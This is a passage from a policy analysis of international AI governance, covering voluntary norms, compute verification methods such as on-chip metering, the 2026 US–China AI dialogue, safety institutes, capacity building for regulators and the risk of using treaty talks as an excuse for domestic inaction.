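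Voluntary norms are the easiest to agree on, and the Pall Mall Process shows how little a government may have to change when it signs up. Some researchers still consider looser cooperation the most realistic choice. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that competition between states, badly functioning international institutions and disagreement over priorities obstruct deeper cooperation. They would instead strengthen and coordinate existing institutions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, say that only a network of separate bodies can keep up with AI's rapid development. Their argument is convincing for sharing test methods, which benefits everyone involved, but less so for a limit that a government could gain by breaking.

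Norms can also become law. Central banks and bank supervisors agree on standards for banks' financial safety through the Basel Committee, which cannot impose them, but national regulators put them into effect. *Position* (2026) proposes common technical protocols for AI that would work alongside national laws, partly because one country may classify a system as low-risk and another as high-risk.

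*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests two other precedents. One is the IAEA's scale for nuclear events, which could inspire shared categories of AI risk. That scale rates events after they happen, so it would suit incident reports better than unreleased AI models. The other is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, under which countries help one another collect evidence. A similar arrangement for AI would address a problem from the Khan case, where prosecutors did not always know what foreign investigators had found about their own citizens.

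### Would the United States, the EU and one more jurisdiction be enough?

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the Basel approach to AI. Mehta considers unanimity unrealistic but claims that shared baseline rules in the United States, the EU and one other large jurisdiction would do much to discourage arbitrage. Mehta includes this claim in a list of remedies and does not test it.

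The claim is plausible for a large commercial developer. American law reaches most of the leading laboratories and most of the advanced chips, and few companies would willingly give up their American and European customers. Adding almost any other big market would make leaving even less attractive.

For other actors, the choice of the third jurisdiction matters a lot. If it is China, common rules would cover nearly every developer close to the frontier. If it is Britain or Japan, Chinese developers could still publish open-weight models that anyone in the three jurisdictions could download. Either version would make little difference to an offshore operator like the one behind ClothOff, because it already avoids courts that could reach its owners.

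The claim also doesn't match the rest of Mehta's proposal, which covers models that laboratories use internally for research and other work. A company that never sells such a model in Europe has no European sales of it to lose. The country that hosts the laboratory and its chips has much more power over internal use than the EU does.

The American part of the arrangement is also missing. Mehta notes that neither BIS nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, can currently require companies to report AI incidents. To discourage free-riding, Mehta proposes publishing each country's progress, recognising other countries' compliant rules and linking participation to export controls. Export controls would probably be the most effective of these, since a country that wants data centres needs chips more than it needs a good public progress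 report.

### What an agreement would have to verify

Ansari finds that American, European and British oversight has relied on developers' own reports of their compute. This may be tolerable inside one country, where a regulator can punish a company for lying, but rival governments would want better evidence.

A club of countries could begin with the records cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the network connected them. Inspectors could use these records now. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, so a developer could avoid detection by splitting a job between providers or using its own computers.

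A treaty between rivals would also require a way to find undeclared sites. Satellites with infrared cameras can detect the heat from a hidden data centre, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of its size. These methods work better for large training runs than for small ones. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts in training, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts.

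Ansari points out that no published study measures how often power monitoring would misidentify other computing as AI training. False alarms would be a serious problem for a treaty, because each one could lead one government to accuse another of cheating.

Meters inside the chips would give more direct evidence. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks across the chip could each count down a permitted amount of computing. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%. But the blocks would be physically exposed across the chip.
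- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but everything would depend on that one processor, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.
- Regulators could use the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

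Ansari recommends using the existing counters for domestic rules when companies cooperate, and sealed processors when the stakes are higher. No working prototype of governance-grade metering exists, so the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips already in use would also remain unmetered after new ones had meters.

Verification can work without making cheating impossible. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations instead of physically preventing them. This is a sensible standard, but the other members of an agreement must be willing to act when they find tampering.

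An agreement on safety tests would require access to the models. Mehta suggests weighting each hour of testing by how much the tester can see. With Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing through an ordinary public interface would count a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals, if the testers were equally independent. Outside evaluators, including national institutes, often get less access than a company's own staff. A government would be even more reluctant to give full access to a rival's inspectors, who could learn how to copy the model.

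### What existed by December 2026

| Arrangement | Binding duties | Voluntary commitments | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | None announced | Talks, a channel for reporting incidents, and an oral understanding on military AI | A first round in September 2026 and a leaders' meeting in November |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | None | Sharing methods and testing models together | Joint tests since 2024 |
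| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No limits on AI development | Expert reports and discussions open to all members | The General Assembly created both in August 2025 |
| Calls by laboratory leaders to slow down together | None | Promises to let outside evaluators work inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises in September 2026 |

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety. Their teams discussed AI that September during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News counts this as the first round of the dialogue and reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

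President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the dialogue would meet again by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

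On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer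 China-US relations* (2026) reports more general remarks by Xi, who called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

The understanding may still be useful, but it would be difficult to verify. A general could take part in the decision by examining each target or by approving a list of 500 after ten seconds. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") points out that Washington has not explained how much involvement is enough. It also recalls that President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

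United Daily News reported that both governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but there seems to be no public account of whether it took place. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and disputes over chips remain unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Talks with so few results can still be worthwhile. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Beijing presumably learns something too. The incident channel could be more useful still, because a warning can help even when neither side trusts the other enough to accept limits. But a government can only warn about incidents it knows of, and American companies aren't generally required by federal law to report AI incidents.

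The network of AI safety institutes is more technical. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched it in November 2024. China was not among them. The institutes test models together to see whether they get comparable results, which they would need before one government could rely on another's tests.

Most AI safety institutes cannot block a model's release. Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Mehta reports that in 2025 the US government redirected its institute, now CAISI, towards standards and innovation and focused its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it belongs to the European Commission, which can enforce the AI Act.

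The UN bodies include many more countries. The scientific panel has 40 experts who summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue gives every UN member a place to discuss AI governance, and the General Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre or order a company to do anything. The panel could still help governments that have no experts of their own and must otherwise rely largely on what AI companies and the leading states tell them.

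In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

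A voluntary slowdown would favour any developer that refused to join, whether in California or in China. Competitors that agree to delay their products may also need protection from antitrust enforcement. Governments would therefore need to be involved even if every leading company wanted to slow down.

### Helping more countries oversee AI

Testing a frontier model takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, a lot of computing power, and access that the developer may refuse. Few governments have all three. Most founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes were rich, and Kenya was the only African one. Most of the UN's 193 members have nothing like Britain's institute.

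Countries that host data centres may have a different shortage, such as Malaysia's lack of information about who uses them. In the United States, CAISI has expert staff but no mandate to make companies report incidents. Training would help Malaysia's inspectors somewhat, but only American lawmakers can give CAISI that mandate.

Much of the help offered to countries is for using AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes efforts to build capacity through education, infrastructure and local businesses so that more people benefit from the technology. A UN resolution that China proposed in 2024 also focused on narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. These goals are worthwhile, but a country can train many programmers and still have nobody who can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about pathogens.

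Free software is one of the more practical ways to support oversight. Britain's institute publishes its testing program, Inspect, so an official in Nairobi can run the same test as one in London. The official still needs access to the model and enough experience to interpret the result. *Position* warns that technical standards could shut out companies from poorer countries and small firms with few compliance staff. It recommends open standards, working examples and cheap ways to comply, all of which would also help a small regulator.

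There is little evidence that such help improves oversight, partly because the programmes are new and partly because of what people measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes governance capacity building for other countries among its indicators and uses international assistance programmes as the evidence. This records what donors offer, but not whether an official in the receiving country later found a dangerous model or investigated a company. The reporting counts for Resolution 1540 have a similar weakness.

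Donors could run a better study by giving several regulators a model with a hidden flaw and seeing how many found it. They could then train half of the regulators, chosen at random, and repeat the exercise with a new flaw. This would resemble the mock attacks that NIST plans for DNA suppliers. It would measure regulators' skill, not their willingness to enforce the law, but it would still be much more informative than a count of workshops.

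Most countries probably do not need to test frontier models themselves. They could accept results from an institute they trust and spend their own money on identifying who uses local data centres and investigating domestic misuse. They would need access to the full results, because a summary showing that a model passed is hard to use if they do not know what the testers tried.

### When waiting for others becomes an excuse

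Some people who favour regulation object that international negotiations can give governments an excuse to do nothing at home. The United States and China can each say they must wait for the other, while companies in both countries carry on as before. A comprehensive agreement may never come, so governments could use this excuse indefinitely.

The excuse is most convincing for a long pause in training, because a country that pauses could lose its lead. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, saying that the United States must stay ahead because its laboratories provide the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By contrast, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027.

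Most proposed rules are much less burdensome than a pause. A government does not need China's consent to deal with biased hiring software. Even rules with strong international benefits often have to start domestically. The incident channel will carry few American warnings if American companies do not report incidents to their government, and CAISI cannot compare test results with foreign institutes if developers do not let it run the tests.

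Domestic law can also make negotiations easier. Chinese officials have little reason to believe an American promise about safety testing while no American law requires the tests, and vice versa. In a November 2026 article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri suggests the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Either country could impose such requirements now and bring its experience to the talks.

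The lack of an agreement may not be what holds the US government back. VOA reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit. Yet *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, and that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". His concern about American companies' value would remain even if China signed a treaty.

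A legislature worried about acting alone could split its law into two parts. Less burdensome duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft, would begin at once, while more burdensome limits would begin only when named countries adopted equivalent ones. The second part would need a review deadline, because lawmakers could otherwise use the condition as another excuse to wait.
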